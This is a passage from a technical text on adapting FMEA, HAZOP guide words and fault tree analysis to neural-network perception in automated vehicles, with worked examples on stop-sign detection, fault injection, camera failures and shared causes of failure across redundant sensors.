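The argument about neurons does not apply to the memory that holds the weights, because that memory has a clear function. It should return the value stored in it, and it fails if it returns anything else, even though nobody knows what the weight contributes to detecting pedestrians.

The classical methods therefore apply to hardware faults almost unchanged. An analyst can list the failure modes, such as a flipped or stuck bit. The causes are physical and include ageing, radiation, electromagnetic fields and heat. Manufacturers can estimate failure rates as they do for other hardware, and error-correcting memory can detect and repair many flipped bits. ISO 26262 already classifies hardware faults by whether they are safe, whether one alone can violate a safety goal, and whether they could remain undetected.

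The effect column is difficult to fill in, partly because the effect of a flipped bit depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the least significant bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which will almost certainly have no visible effect. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the results that depend on it are likely to be useless. The damage is more limited with 8-bit integers, which many vehicle chips use, because one flipped bit can move the weight by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256. A network has too many weights for anyone to work out the consequences by reasoning alone, so researchers introduce faults deliberately and observe the output.

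In *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Munir (2026) damaged the weights of YOLOP in five patterns that researchers had derived from hardware faults. The patterns are named after their shapes: single-point, row, column, bullet-wake and shattered-glass. He mostly added random noise of adjustable strength, although his software can also flip bits. He then compared the output with that of an undamaged copy, using measures such as the overlap of the marked areas, the change in the number of detected objects and the drop in confidence. He applied a fixed rule to these measures to decide whether the output was still usable.

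Each pattern allowed 204,000 possible configurations, too many to run, so Munir drew a random sample of 385 for each pattern. The number comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion,

n = z²·p(1 − p)/e²

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, e = 0.05 is the margin of error, and p = 0.5 is the proportion that requires the largest sample. This gives 384.16, which rounds up to 385.

Damage in the row and shattered-glass patterns corrupted the output significantly more than damage at a single point. The lane lines were the most sensitive output, while the confidence of detected objects was comparatively robust. The faults mainly distorted the shape and position of what the network marked, and objects generally did not vanish. A team that listed only "no output" as the effect of a memory fault in its FMEA would therefore miss the more typical result, a lane line in slightly the wrong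 place, which a simple check for missing output would not catch.

The sample is large enough to compare the patterns but too small to establish that a dangerous effect is rare. Even if none of the 385 runs had produced an unusable output, the true proportion could have been as high as 0.8% at 95% confidence. The proportion is also conditional on a fault having occurred, so the analyst has to multiply it by the fault rate to get a failure rate. For example, if a fault occurs 10⁻⁷ times per hour and makes the output unusable in a tenth of cases, the failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

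Because Munir uses an undamaged copy of the network as the reference, his experiment also cannot detect errors that both copies make. If both miss a pedestrian, the comparison shows no difference. Fault injection measures how much a malfunction adds to the network's errors, but it does not reveal functional insufficiencies that were there from the start. The analyst needs failure modes defined against the required output to cover those.

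### The extended AIAG/VDA taxonomy

The AIAG and VDA handbook lists seven ways in which any function can fail. Because the list covers functions rather than parts, an analyst can apply it to a network without examining the network's internals. Campean and colleagues examined whether the list suits systems that contain AI and found that this depends on the type of variable the function outputs. A continuous variable, such as a distance, can be too large or too small. A categorical variable, such as the class of an object, takes one of a fixed set of values.

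Campean and colleagues analysed an adaptive cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match. Drivers have complained that such systems brake harshly after detecting a limit that is too low, or miss a sign and let the car exceed the limit. The analysis treated the function as if it had not yet been designed. The sign recognition system has to output the speed limit, which is categorical, and the distance to where it takes effect, which is continuous. It must also finish processing each image before the next arrives. The table below applies their scheme to the two outputs, with invented examples.

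| Failure mode | Speed limit | Distance to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| No function | System reports no limit | System reports no distance |
| Partial function | System reports 30 instead of 80 | Distance is too short |
| Degraded function | Not applicable | Distance becomes less accurate over the years |
| Intermittent function | Limit appears and disappears from frame to frame | Distance appears and disappears from frame to frame |
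| Unintended function | System reports a limit where there is no sign | System reports a distance to a sign that does not exist |
| Exceeding function | Not applicable | Distance is too long |
| Delayed function | Limit arrives after the deadline | Distance arrives after the deadline |
| Early function (new) | Limit arrives before it is due | Distance arrives before it is due |

Campean and colleagues consider "degraded" and "exceeding" irrelevant to categorical outputs because any wrong category is a wrong value, which they classify as "partial function". They added "early function" because teams could otherwise classify a correct value that arrives too soon in several ways, such as "unintended" or "intermittent". The new entry also reminds engineers to consider early outputs.

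Late outputs are also hard to classify. Calling a short delay "intermittent function" and a long one "no function" would require the team to consider the consequences of the delay before naming the failure mode, which might bias its judgement of the effects. Campean and colleagues recommend that the timing requirement state how to grade a delay.

The analysis covers the limit and the distance separately and then combines the results, on the grounds that the system can misread a limit and still get the distance right. If the two outputs tended to fail together, the analysis would have to include the correlation.

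One weakness of the scheme is that its own speed-limit example puts two opposite errors under "partial function". Reading 80 as 30 causes harsh braking, and reading 30 as 80 causes speeding, the same two dangers that drivers complained about. Speed limits are categories with an order, so splitting the row into "too low" and "too high" would solve the problem. For classes without an order, such as pedestrian, cyclist and van, a team might need separate rows for the most dangerous confusions. A complete list would be unmanageable, since even 12 classes allow 132 ways of mistaking one for another.

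It also seems premature to rule out degradation for categorical outputs, because a team that follows the scheme strictly would then have no row for a gradual decline in accuracy. Although a single misread sign cannot be "degraded", the share of signs the network reads correctly can fall over the years. Abrecht and colleagues describe how this happens when sensors age or when new kinds of vehicles and clothing appear.

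Campean and colleagues call their case study a preliminary validation. It shows that one can fill in the categories for a function that contains a neural network. It does not compare teams with and without the extended list, so nobody knows yet whether the list helps engineers find more failure modes or agree on them more often. Applying the list to object detectors, which output many objects at once, requires further work on the FMEA worksheet, and planners need failure modes that refer to paths instead of objects.

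### Causes in the failure mode column

Engineers at Bosch have published lists of safety concerns that are a common source of confusion. Willers and colleagues listed nine concerns in 2020, and Abrecht and colleagues later revised these into fourteen. They kept six unchanged, expanded the other three into six, and added two. Their list covers perception networks trained on labelled data, and they define a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency.

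Entries such as "brittleness" and "insufficient labelling quality" look like failure modes but are too broad to use as such in an FMEA. Insufficient labelling quality, for example, could lead to a missed pedestrian, a phantom obstacle or nothing at all, depending on which labels are wrong. The team therefore has no basis for a severity rating and will probably enter 10 to be safe. If it does the same for every concern, all fourteen rows will have the same severity, and the table will not help the team set priorities.

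The concern fits much better in the cause column. The failure mode is then "misses wheelchair users", the cause is that annotators left them unlabelled, and the control might be a second annotator who checks a sample of the images. If bad labels also lead the network to report phantom obstacles, that failure mode gets a separate row with its own severity. Abrecht and colleagues also look beyond the output, because the same output insufficiency can have different triggering conditions, depending on the underlying concern, and may then need different remedies.

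Willers and colleagues note, however, that some concerns are not causes and only make it hard to assess whether a network is safe. For example, if nearly identical images from one video end up in both the training set and the test set, the test results will be too good. Developers are then less likely to notice when the network misses someone, although the duplication does not cause the miss. In an FMEA, such a concern should worsen the detection rating. One possible assignment of all fourteen concerns follows.

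| Group | Concerns that can serve as causes | Concerns that affect detection |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | ODD too complex to specify fully; data that do not cover the ODD; changes in the world over time | |
| Data | Poor labels; biases; mismatch between the development data and the data in use | Leakage between training and test data |
| Network | Side effects of design and training choices; brittleness; unreliable estimates of uncertainty | Incomprehensibility |
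| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Metrics that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Poor labels belong in both columns if they also occur in the test set. A network is brittle if small changes to an image that preserve its meaning can greatly change the network's output. Abrecht and colleagues call brittleness a source of functional insufficiencies, but it seems to be a functional insufficiency itself. An analyst who enters it as a cause should probably also ask which training choice produced it.

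Similarly, not all of the five weaknesses that Sämann and colleagues attribute to neural networks are failure modes. A lack of generalisation or robustness is a functional insufficiency. A lack of plausibility, such as detecting a pedestrian of physically impossible size, describes an output and could serve as a failure mode. A lack of efficiency can lead to a late output, which is also a failure mode. A lack of explainability produces no error by itself, but it makes errors harder to trace.

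The classical FMEA worksheet has one column for the cause of a failure, which is enough when the cause is a corroded connector. When a network misses a pedestrian at dusk, that column has to hold the poor light, the network's weakness on dim figures and the lack of dusk images in the training set. Separating these causes is useful because a different team can act on each.

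## FMEA applied to the outputs of a perception network

Designers specify what a perception network should output but not what its layers should compute, so an FMEA of the network starts from the outputs. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki (2019) took this approach in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving*. According to Schmitt and colleagues, the paper applies an FMEA to a classification model and tries it on an automated driving case. Later studies have covered traffic signs, lane keeping and cruise control. They differ mainly in how the analyst finds the entries in the FMEA table and whether the analyst rates them.

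### From confusions to rows

A classifier assigns each object to one of a fixed set of classes, so the analyst can draw a grid with the true class down one side and the reported class along the other. Every cell off the diagonal is a possible failure mode. The grid quickly becomes too large to use directly as classes are added. The German traffic sign images in Hawkins's use case for BSI fall into 43 classes, so there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions.

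The analyst must first merge classes that the car should treat alike. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) derives categories from legal requirements, safety and the needs of perception. Its results rest on argument and, as the paper acknowledges, still need validation. The safety categories matter most for an FMEA because classes that lead to the same driving behaviour can share a row.

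She then asks how each remaining confusion would affect the car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts a perception error as safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision. A phantom obstacle in the next lane, for example, may not trigger any action. The paper also separates errors that overstate a danger from those that understate it, and severe consequences from only material damage. Applying this criterion requires knowing the planner, so a supplier who sells the same network to two carmakers may have to fill in the effect column twice.

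Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, carried such an analysis through to a risk score. Their worksheet lists functions, failure modes and effects, and they calculate the risk of each failure mode as

R = P × S

where P is the probability of the failure and S its severity. A network that reads a 20 km/h limit as 70 may cause the car to speed, whereas one that takes a school crossing sign for a cycle crossing sign still alerts the car to vulnerable people ahead. Gao and colleagues used the scores to weight the votes of three networks, giving more influence to those with lower risk, and report fewer high-severity misclassifications as a result. As with the RPN, however, a frequent but harmless confusion can score higher than a rare and dangerous one.

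### Guide words for perception

A grid of confusions has no cell for an object that the network never reports, or reports too late. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, use guide words to look for such errors. Their method adapts HAZOP, not FMEA, but its "deviation" column serves the same purpose as the failure mode column in FMEA, so an analyst can copy the entries across.

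Molloy and McDermid assume that someone has already analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle. They divide the driving system into four elements, Sense, Understand, Decide and Act, and examine the information that passes from Understand to Decide. The decision software cannot check this information against another source, so wrong information can make it behave unsafely even when it works correctly. They use the term "hazardous internal system state" for a significant difference between the car's model of its surroundings and reality.

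The analyst describes a scenario, including the type of road, the goal and the weather, and picks a parameter such as the distance to the car in front. She applies each guide word to the parameter and records the deviation, the hazard, the situation, the consequences, credible causes and any new safety requirement. The table below lists the ten guide words with invented examples for a stop sign detector.

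| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Relevant object missed | No box around the sign |
| More | Several objects too many | Extra boxes around reflections in a shop window |
| Less | Several objects too few | One box where there are three signs |
| As well as | An object that is not there | Box around an advertising board |
| Part of | An object that is there goes missing | Sign half hidden by leaves has no box |
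| Other than | Wrong class | Stop sign reported as no entry |
| Reverse | Value with the wrong sign | Sign placed left of the lane instead of right |
| Early | Detected sooner than necessary | Car brakes for the sign at the next junction |
| Late | Detected too late for safe behaviour | First box when the car is 20 metres away |
| Intermittent | Present in some images but not in others | Box appears and disappears |

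Several of the words overlap, and Molloy and McDermid think experience might reduce them to "false positive" and "false negative". They kept "more" and "less" because a network can also miscount objects. They dropped the traditional words "before" and "after", and added "intermittent" because of past accidents and malfunctions.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected the danger of a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which is a "late" deviation. Before that, it had repeatedly changed its classification of her, which is an "intermittent" deviation. Each change looks like a minor error in an FMEA of the classifier alone. However, the software discarded an object's previous path whenever it reclassified the object, and at one point it predicted that Herzberg would move along the turning lanes when she was crossing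 the road. An analyst could have found this danger only by knowing how the next function used the class.

For continuous outputs, the analyst can often calculate the effect. A car taking a bend of radius r at speed v has a lateral acceleration of v²/r, and Molloy and McDermid give 3 m/s² as the limit in normal operation. If the network outputs a radius of 250 metres for a bend whose true radius is 150 metres, a "more" deviation, the planner would allow a speed of 27.4 m/s (about 99 km/h), because 27.4²/250 is 3 m/s². On the real bend the acceleration would be 5 m/s², their limit for an emergency manoeuvre.

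To the objection that competent designers would find such problems anyway, they reply that cars already on sale have malfunctioned. This shows that some method is needed, but not that this one is adequate. They had applied it themselves to lane centring, cruise control and two other driver assistance functions, and were only beginning to try it on a small delivery robot. They also note that the effect of a deviation can change with the operating mode. Underestimating the relative speed of the car in front has different consequences when moving off from a standstill and when holding a steady speed, so the table needs another column for the mode.

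### Four rows for a stop sign detector

Hawkins's use case contains no FMEA, but its requirements provide most of what one needs. A camera sends frames to pre-processing software, which passes them to a network that draws boxes and assigns sign types. An object database combines the results with other information, and a decision component determines whether the car should stop. The network must meet three safety requirements:

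- It must detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign exists within 80 metres.
- It must rarely report a stop sign where there is none.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The four rows below follow from them. The effects of false and misplaced detections and most of the triggering conditions come largely from Hawkins. The other entries are illustrative.

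| Failure mode | Effect on the vehicle | Triggering conditions | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: the car passes the sign without enough detections to act on | Car enters the junction without stopping | Fog, glare, damaged or half-hidden sign | Tests in these conditions; map of known stop signs |
| False: detections of a non-existent sign persist long enough for the car to brake | Car stops without reason; risk of a rear-end collision or sudden overtaking | Tree or advertising board that resembles a sign | Estimate from the GPS position of how likely a stop sign is |
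| Misplaced: the reported position is more than 1.2 metres out | Car obeys a sign meant for other traffic, or ignores its own | Dense junctions; signs at an angle | Comparison with the map; position averaged over several frames |
| Late: enough detections arrive only after the last point for comfortable braking | Car brakes hard or stops beyond the line | Fog; sign hidden behind a van until the last moment | Lower speed in poor visibility |

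The entry for misplaced signs is probably too broad. A two-metre error along the road changes the stopping point slightly, but the same error sideways can assign the sign to another lane. A team might split the entry in two, with a different severity for each direction.

Hawkins turns the three requirements into a single target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines missed signs, false detections and box accuracy, and developers need it to compare candidate networks. It is of little use for filling in an FMEA, because two networks can both score 0.90 when one misses more signs and the other makes more false detections. Developers in the use case therefore also consider the balance of missed and false detections when choosing between candidates. Hawkins says that they must consider how each error affects the vehicle, which is the information recorded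 in the FMEA's effect column.

### Frames and encounters

All four rows describe an encounter, meaning one approach to one sign, whereas the 95% requirement counts frames. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, or about 115 frames at 20 frames per second. Three invented detectors show how much encounters can differ for the same frame count. The examples assume constant speed and the same number of frames for each sign.

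| Detector | Correct frames | Signs never detected | Signs detected only from 40 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses every twentieth frame of every sign | 95% | None | None |
| Misses one sign in twenty in every frame | 95% | 5% | None |
| Misses one sign in ten until it is 40 metres away | 95% | None | 10% |

All three detectors meet the requirement. The first would probably never cause an accident, because the decision component has more than a hundred other frames for each sign. With the second, a car that encounters 40 stop signs per 1,000 miles drives through two of them. The third is dangerous at higher speeds. Stopping from 80 km/h within 40 metres requires braking at about 6.2 m/s², even with no reaction time, and this may not be possible on a wet road. Stopping within 80 metres requires only 3.1 m/s².

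Hawkins correctly starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives the probability of failing to detect a single sign. In the use case, the system architect can also specify in how many frames the car needs to detect each sign. The final requirement loses this per-sign information because it gives only an overall percentage of frames. A second clause could restore it, such as "the network shall detect at least 99.9% of signs in ten or more frames before the car is 60 metres away".

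The frame count can also be too strict. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, work backward from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle to the sequences of errors that could produce it. Suppose such an analysis found that scattered misses in up to a quarter of the frames never make the car stop late. A detector with scattered misses in 20% of the frames would then be good enough, although it would fail a requirement to be right in 95% of them. The limit would be different for another car or driving function.

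False detections have the same problem. The second safety requirement says that the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". It probably means that the network must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one. A false detection rate just below 1% amounts to about 720 false detections per hour at 20 frames per second. If the car braked only after three detections in a row, and errors in successive frames were independent, it would brake for a nonexistent sign about once in 14 hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will usually look like one in the next, so the true rate could be far higher.

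*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) likewise distinguishes a misperception in one frame from a pattern of misperceptions over a drive. An FMEA can include both by listing the single-frame error as a cause and the failed encounter as the failure mode. Developers still need per-frame figures because they can measure these on any collection of labelled images, whereas per-encounter figures require complete video sequences.

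*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the railway research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for perception. "On demand" means each time the system has to do its job, so a system that meets this target may overlook one dangerous obstacle in a hundred, regardless of how many frames show each obstacle.

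### Rating occurrence and detection

A team can base the occurrence rating for a corroded connector on years of warranty claims. For a missed stop sign, the team has to estimate the probability from tests, and a more reliable network needs more tests. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that accurate failure probabilities for reliable perception components require large amounts of data, and that developers must therefore quantify the uncertainty of their estimates.

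If a network detects every sign in n independent encounters, the probability of a miss is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). Developers therefore need 30,000 encounters without a miss to show that the network misses fewer than one sign in 10,000. At 40 signs per 1,000 miles, that takes 750,000 miles of driving. Several thousand frames from the same approach to a sign count as one encounter. If the developers retrain the network, they can't simply assume the result still holds.

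The detection rating is also difficult to apply, because it can refer either to tests before release or to checks in the moving car. Gao and colleagues leave it out because their system works in real time. That is understandable for a single classifier, but it gives a car that compares each sign with a map the same score as one that does not. The AIAG and VDA handbook's supplementary FMEA for monitoring in operation suits a car with such checks better, because it has a separate rating for how well the vehicle detects a fault and responds.

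For tests before release, a low detection rating can understate the risk that remains. If a test reveals that a connector corrodes, engineers can usually fix the problem by changing the connector, but a network that misses half-hidden signs may still miss some of them after retraining. Because the test was good at finding the weakness, the team enters a low detection rating and the RPN falls, even if many of the misses remain. The team should lower the rating only if finding the problem also leads to a remedy that works.

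In a moving car, how hard an error is to detect depends on the kind of error. Other software can compare the box from a false detection with the map or with earlier frames, but a missed sign produces no output, not even a low confidence score to serve as a warning. It may be easier to detect the condition that triggers the miss. In Hawkins's system, the pre-processing software can reject frames that are too dark or too noisy, which could trigger a safe response by the vehicle. Developers can measure how well this control works. If the network misses 50 signs in a test and the software had rejected the frames for 35 of them, the control catches 70% of these misses. It does not catch misses that happen in good light because leaves hide the sign.

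### Exposure multiplied by error probability

One proposal for the occurrence rating is to divide it into two factors: how often the car meets a triggering condition, and how likely the network is to err when it does. For conditions t₁ to tₙ that do not overlap and together cover all encounters,

P(miss) = P(t₁) × P(miss | t₁) + … + P(tₙ) × P(miss | tₙ)

With invented values, the calculation for the stop sign detector could look like this.

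| Condition | Share of encounters | Signs missed in this condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Low sun in the camera | 4% | 3% | 0.12% |
| Everything else | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |

The network misses about 0.4% of signs overall. On a foggy coast, where dense fog accounts for 10% of encounters, the total rises to 2.2%. The team can calculate this from weather records without retesting the network, which would not be possible with a single occurrence rating. The team can also use the table to estimate the effect of a control. For example, disabling automated driving in dense fog would avoid about half of the original misses.

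The calculation is no more reliable than the estimate in its last row, "everything else", which includes the triggering conditions nobody has thought of and is the hardest to measure. Developers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss even to show that the network misses no more than 0.1% of signs in this row. If they omit the row because no known trigger applies, they assume that the network makes no errors outside its known weaknesses.

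Conditions can also occur together. Fog and a half-hidden sign might each cause a modest number of misses but together make the sign almost undetectable. Hawkins lists six features of the environment with three or four levels each: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. They allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, far too many for separate rows. The verification data in the use case therefore include extra images of combinations that experts consider especially hard, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Thomas and Conrad discuss a similar idea for trains, which is to divide the operating conditions into small domains and check both the training data and the network's performance for each one.

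All the factors must also use the same unit, in this case encounters with stop signs. Fog may occur in 1% of driving hours but in a different share of encounters, and the error probability must be per encounter, not per frame. Simulated fog adds uncertainty because Hawkins's haze level of 0.5 does not correspond to any stated visibility in metres. The vehicle-level hazard analysis under ISO 26262 already rates exposure to driving situations, so if the vehicle team has reduced its requirement because fog is rare, the FMEA team must not count that rarity again.

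Under these conditions the proposal is a clear improvement on a single guess, but it works with probabilities, not with the usual ratings from 1 to 10. Multiplying an exposure rating of 3 by an error rating of 8 gives 24, which does not correspond to any probability. The team should multiply the probabilities first and then convert the result to a rating.

### Guide words and grouped test errors

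An analyst can write the row "detects the sign late" before anyone has trained the network, using only a description of the output and a list of guide words. Rows written this early can influence the requirements, and they can include errors that the test data could never reveal. For example, a collection of separate images cannot show that a detection was late or intermittent, because the images have no sequence in time. However, the rows are general. They do not specify conditions such as fog or leaves, and the analyst does not know how often, if ever, the network makes the error.

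Rows can also come from test results. Developers sort the network's errors by recorded conditions and look for groups with a high error rate, as in the earlier example of pedestrians missed at dusk. Each such group becomes a row that gives the condition and its measured error rate, so the team can assign ratings and propose a remedy.

Such a search can also produce rows by chance. Hawkins's six features have 21 levels in all, which form 183 pairs from different features, such as "high fog and dark". If developers test every pair at a 5% false-alarm rate, about nine will look worse than average even if none affects the network. The developers should confirm each suspicious group on new images before adding it to the FMEA.

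*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) recommends combining both directions. For a pedestrian detector, it sets out a table similar to an FMEA, listing classes of error, the underlying insufficiencies, their causes, and measures for design and operation. It also proposes working backward from individual safety-related failures found during validation. Guide words could supply the initial rows, and groups of similar errors could then split them. For example, "misses the sign" would become "misses half-hidden signs in low light" and a row for all other misses, each with its own rate. Rows for which the tests find no errors should stay in the table, since the test data may lack the conditions that produce those errors.

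### Camera failures with measured effects

Experiments can also determine the effects of failures that analysts have already identified. Ceccarelli and Secci identified the failure modes of a vehicle camera component by component. At the camera level, these failures had only two effects, an altered image or no image. An FMEA that stopped there would list the same effect for a single dead pixel and an ice-covered lens, so they measured how the altered images affected object detectors.

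They wrote software that reproduces the failures in ordinary images and defined 130 configurations. These included 25 levels of blur, 36 patterns of dirt, 16 kinds of scratched lens and 10 levels of brightness, from black to almost white. The images came from KITTI, a collection of 7,481 labelled street scenes from Karlsruhe. Four single-camera detectors and two stereo detectors processed the altered images.

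The measure was average precision for cars. Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector finds. Average precision is the mean of the precision at 40 levels of recall. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the labelled box by at least 70%. The drop in average precision from clean to altered images measures the failure's effect on the detector. Ceccarelli and Secci report that the six detectors showed common trends, and that some failures were clearly dangerous and others almost negligible.

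Blur is one failure mode of the camera, but its 25 levels range from very light to very strong, and no single severity rating fits all of them. A team could set a threshold, such as the level at which the detector's average precision falls by a tenth, and create an FMEA row for blur above it. An average over all 130 configurations would not be an estimate of risk, because the number of configurations for each failure mode is unrelated to how often it occurs. Dirt accounts for 36 of them because Ceccarelli and Secci had that many suitable pictures of dirty lenses.

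The experiment left out failures that produce no image, such as water in the housing, and those without one definite effect, such as heat or salt corrosion. Ceccarelli and Secci note that a missing or completely black image is easy to detect, although software can hardly recover the original. A lightly blurred image is probably harder to detect, because it still looks like a normal input.

Training on altered images may also serve as a control. One of the detectors, FastBox, was trained on images with randomly altered brightness and contrast, and Ceccarelli and Secci conjecture that such training can make a network more robust to similar camera failures. If they are right, the effect column would need different entries for the same camera fault in different networks, and a carmaker that retrained its detector would have to repeat the measurements.

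Average precision is computed over separate images, so it does not show whether a detector loses the same car for two seconds or different cars for one frame each. Ceccarelli and Secci therefore also damaged the front camera of a simulated self-driving car, which has to make decisions from one frame to the next. Such runs come closer to providing what the effect column of a vehicle FMEA needs, since that column lists collisions rather than errors in bounding boxes. The occurrence column still needs data on how often lenses crack or ice over in service, which a carmaker would have to look for in its repair records.

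## Fault trees and the problem of shared causes

An FMEA row covers one failure, but many cars carry several sensors so that one can detect what another misses. To judge how much safety a second sensor adds, engineers need the probability that both miss the same object. A fault tree is the classical way to calculate it, and the result depends heavily on whether the sensors share weaknesses.

### Network errors as basic events

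Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, treat a network's misclassifications as basic events of a fault tree, alongside ordinary faults such as propeller faults. One of their case studies is an underwater vehicle, but the procedure would also work for a car. The team first uses HAZOP to find hazards, their causes and their consequences. HAZOP results are difficult to convert directly into a fault tree, so the team then links each cause to its consequence through a chain of intermediate events. The causes become basic events, the consequences become top events, and the analyst chooses gates for the intermediate events.

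The team can also work backwards from a tolerable probability of the top event to a target for the network. Suppose the top event is that the planner receives no data about a pedestrian ahead, and the vehicle team tolerates this in one encounter in 100,000. The top event occurs if a software fault loses the whole object list, which has probability 10⁻⁶, or if the camera network and the radar both miss the pedestrian. The radar misses 1% of pedestrians, so the camera network's miss probability p must satisfy 10⁻⁶ + 0.01p ≤ 10⁻⁵, which gives a maximum of 0.09%. If the network misses more, the developers can retrain it, or the team can improve another part of the system.

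Dong and colleagues express the network's target as a probability of misclassification per random input,

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies the input x and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, which gives the likelihood that x is the next input. They note that this definition treats successive inputs as independent, which is rarely true of successive camera frames.

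A functional insufficiency is harder to represent in a fault tree than a broken part. Corrosion of a connector is an event with a rate, whereas a network's weakness at detecting dim figures is permanent. The analyst therefore enters two events under an AND gate, the triggering condition and a miss given that condition. The proposal for the FMEA's occurrence rating uses the same two factors.

Redundancy also helps less when the component is a neural network. A second brake pressure sensor of the same model is unlikely to corrode at the same moment as the first, but a second copy of a network will normally make the same error when given the same image. Even two different networks can both be affected by dusk, so the same triggering condition may belong in several branches of the tree.

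### Cause trees and component trees

ISO 21448 recommends cause tree analysis in combination with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur, according to Gansch and colleagues. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that the standard considers functional insufficiencies of the whole vehicle as well as those of its elements, so a tree can include both. A small cause tree for the pedestrian at dusk could read:

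- Top event: the car does not stop for a pedestrian at dusk. This happens if either of the following does (OR gate):
  - The car is going too fast to stop, which takes both of the following (AND gate):
    - The specification does not require a lower speed in poor light.
    - A pedestrian first comes into view at short range.
  - The planner has no data about the pedestrian, which takes all of the following (AND gate):
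    - The pedestrian wears dark clothes.
    - The network gives low scores to dim figures.
    - No other sensor reports an obstacle.

None of the causes in this tree is a broken part, although a memory fault could also remove the pedestrian from the object list. *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (Zeller, 2022) combines both kinds of cause. The method extends component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree and failures pass from one component to the next through inputs and outputs. Zeller adds deficiencies, which are functional weaknesses of a component, and mitigation measures for faults and deficiencies.

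For the camera network, the output failure "pedestrian missing" could result from a memory fault or from the weakness on dim figures, and a check that rejects dark frames could be a measure. After retraining, the analyst may only have to revise this small tree and recalculate the rest. There is little published evidence that the approach works on real cars. *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) demonstrated the older component fault trees on a self-driving toy vehicle, covering both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

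Component trees suit an industry in which suppliers develop parts without knowing the whole car. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 allows a supplier to develop such a part as an "element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about how the carmaker will use the part, then derives the relevant insufficiencies and a permitted rate for each from those assumptions. It documents the assumptions and the triggering conditions it has found.

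The carmaker can enter the suppliers' rates in its own fault tree, but it can miss a shared cause when it does so. If the suppliers of the camera and the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, both list fog, each will give a rate for its own component. An analyst who enters these rates as two separate basic events under an AND gate assumes that the camera and the lidar encounter fog independently.

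### Two channels in fog

Suppose a car has two perception channels, each consisting of a sensor and its network, and each channel misses 5% of objects. The AND formula gives a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance that both miss the same object. Now suppose 10% of encounters happen in fog, and each channel misses 40% of objects in fog and about 1.1% otherwise.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Missed by each channel | Missed by both | Contribution to joint misses |
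|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10% | 40% | 16% | 1.6% |
| No fog | 90% | 1.1% | 0.012% | 0.011% |
| All encounters | 100% | 5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Each channel still misses 5% overall, but they miss together about 1.6% of the time, over six times as often as the AND formula gives. The true rate may be higher, because this estimate assumes that the channels err independently in fog. If some fog is denser than the rest, they will fail together more often, up to about 4% of the time, which is the share of encounters in which each channel misses an object in fog.

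There is a general formula behind the table. Let m be the miss rate in a given condition, the same for both channels, and p its average over all conditions. If the channels err independently within each condition, then

P(both miss) = p² + Var(m)

where Var(m) is the variance of the miss rate across conditions. Here it is 0.0136, which added to 0.0025 gives 0.0161. For two different channels, the covariance of their miss rates replaces the variance, so what counts is whether the channels have trouble in the same conditions. Replacing the second channel with one that misses 10% of objects regardless of fog would reduce joint misses from 1.6% to 0.5%, even though the new channel misses twice as many objects on average.

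An ordinary fault tree can reproduce the 1.6% if the analyst enters fog as one basic event that feeds both branches. The main minimal cut set then contains fog, a miss by the first channel in fog and a miss by the second channel in fog. This works only for shared causes that someone has thought of. Engineers therefore also search for shared causes separately, and VDA (2025) lists common cause analysis as its own method alongside fault tree analysis.

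To account for shared causes they have not identified, reliability engineers sometimes use a beta factor, the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other channel. A beta factor of about 0.3 would give the same result as the fog. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns that such parameters are hard to estimate because failures are rare.

The framework, which BMW used for its first driving system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, also illustrates why engineers want to assume independence. In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect her. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times. Adding one to the number of misses and two to the number of trials, so that no estimate is zero, gives miss probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent,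 the probability that at least two sensors miss is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

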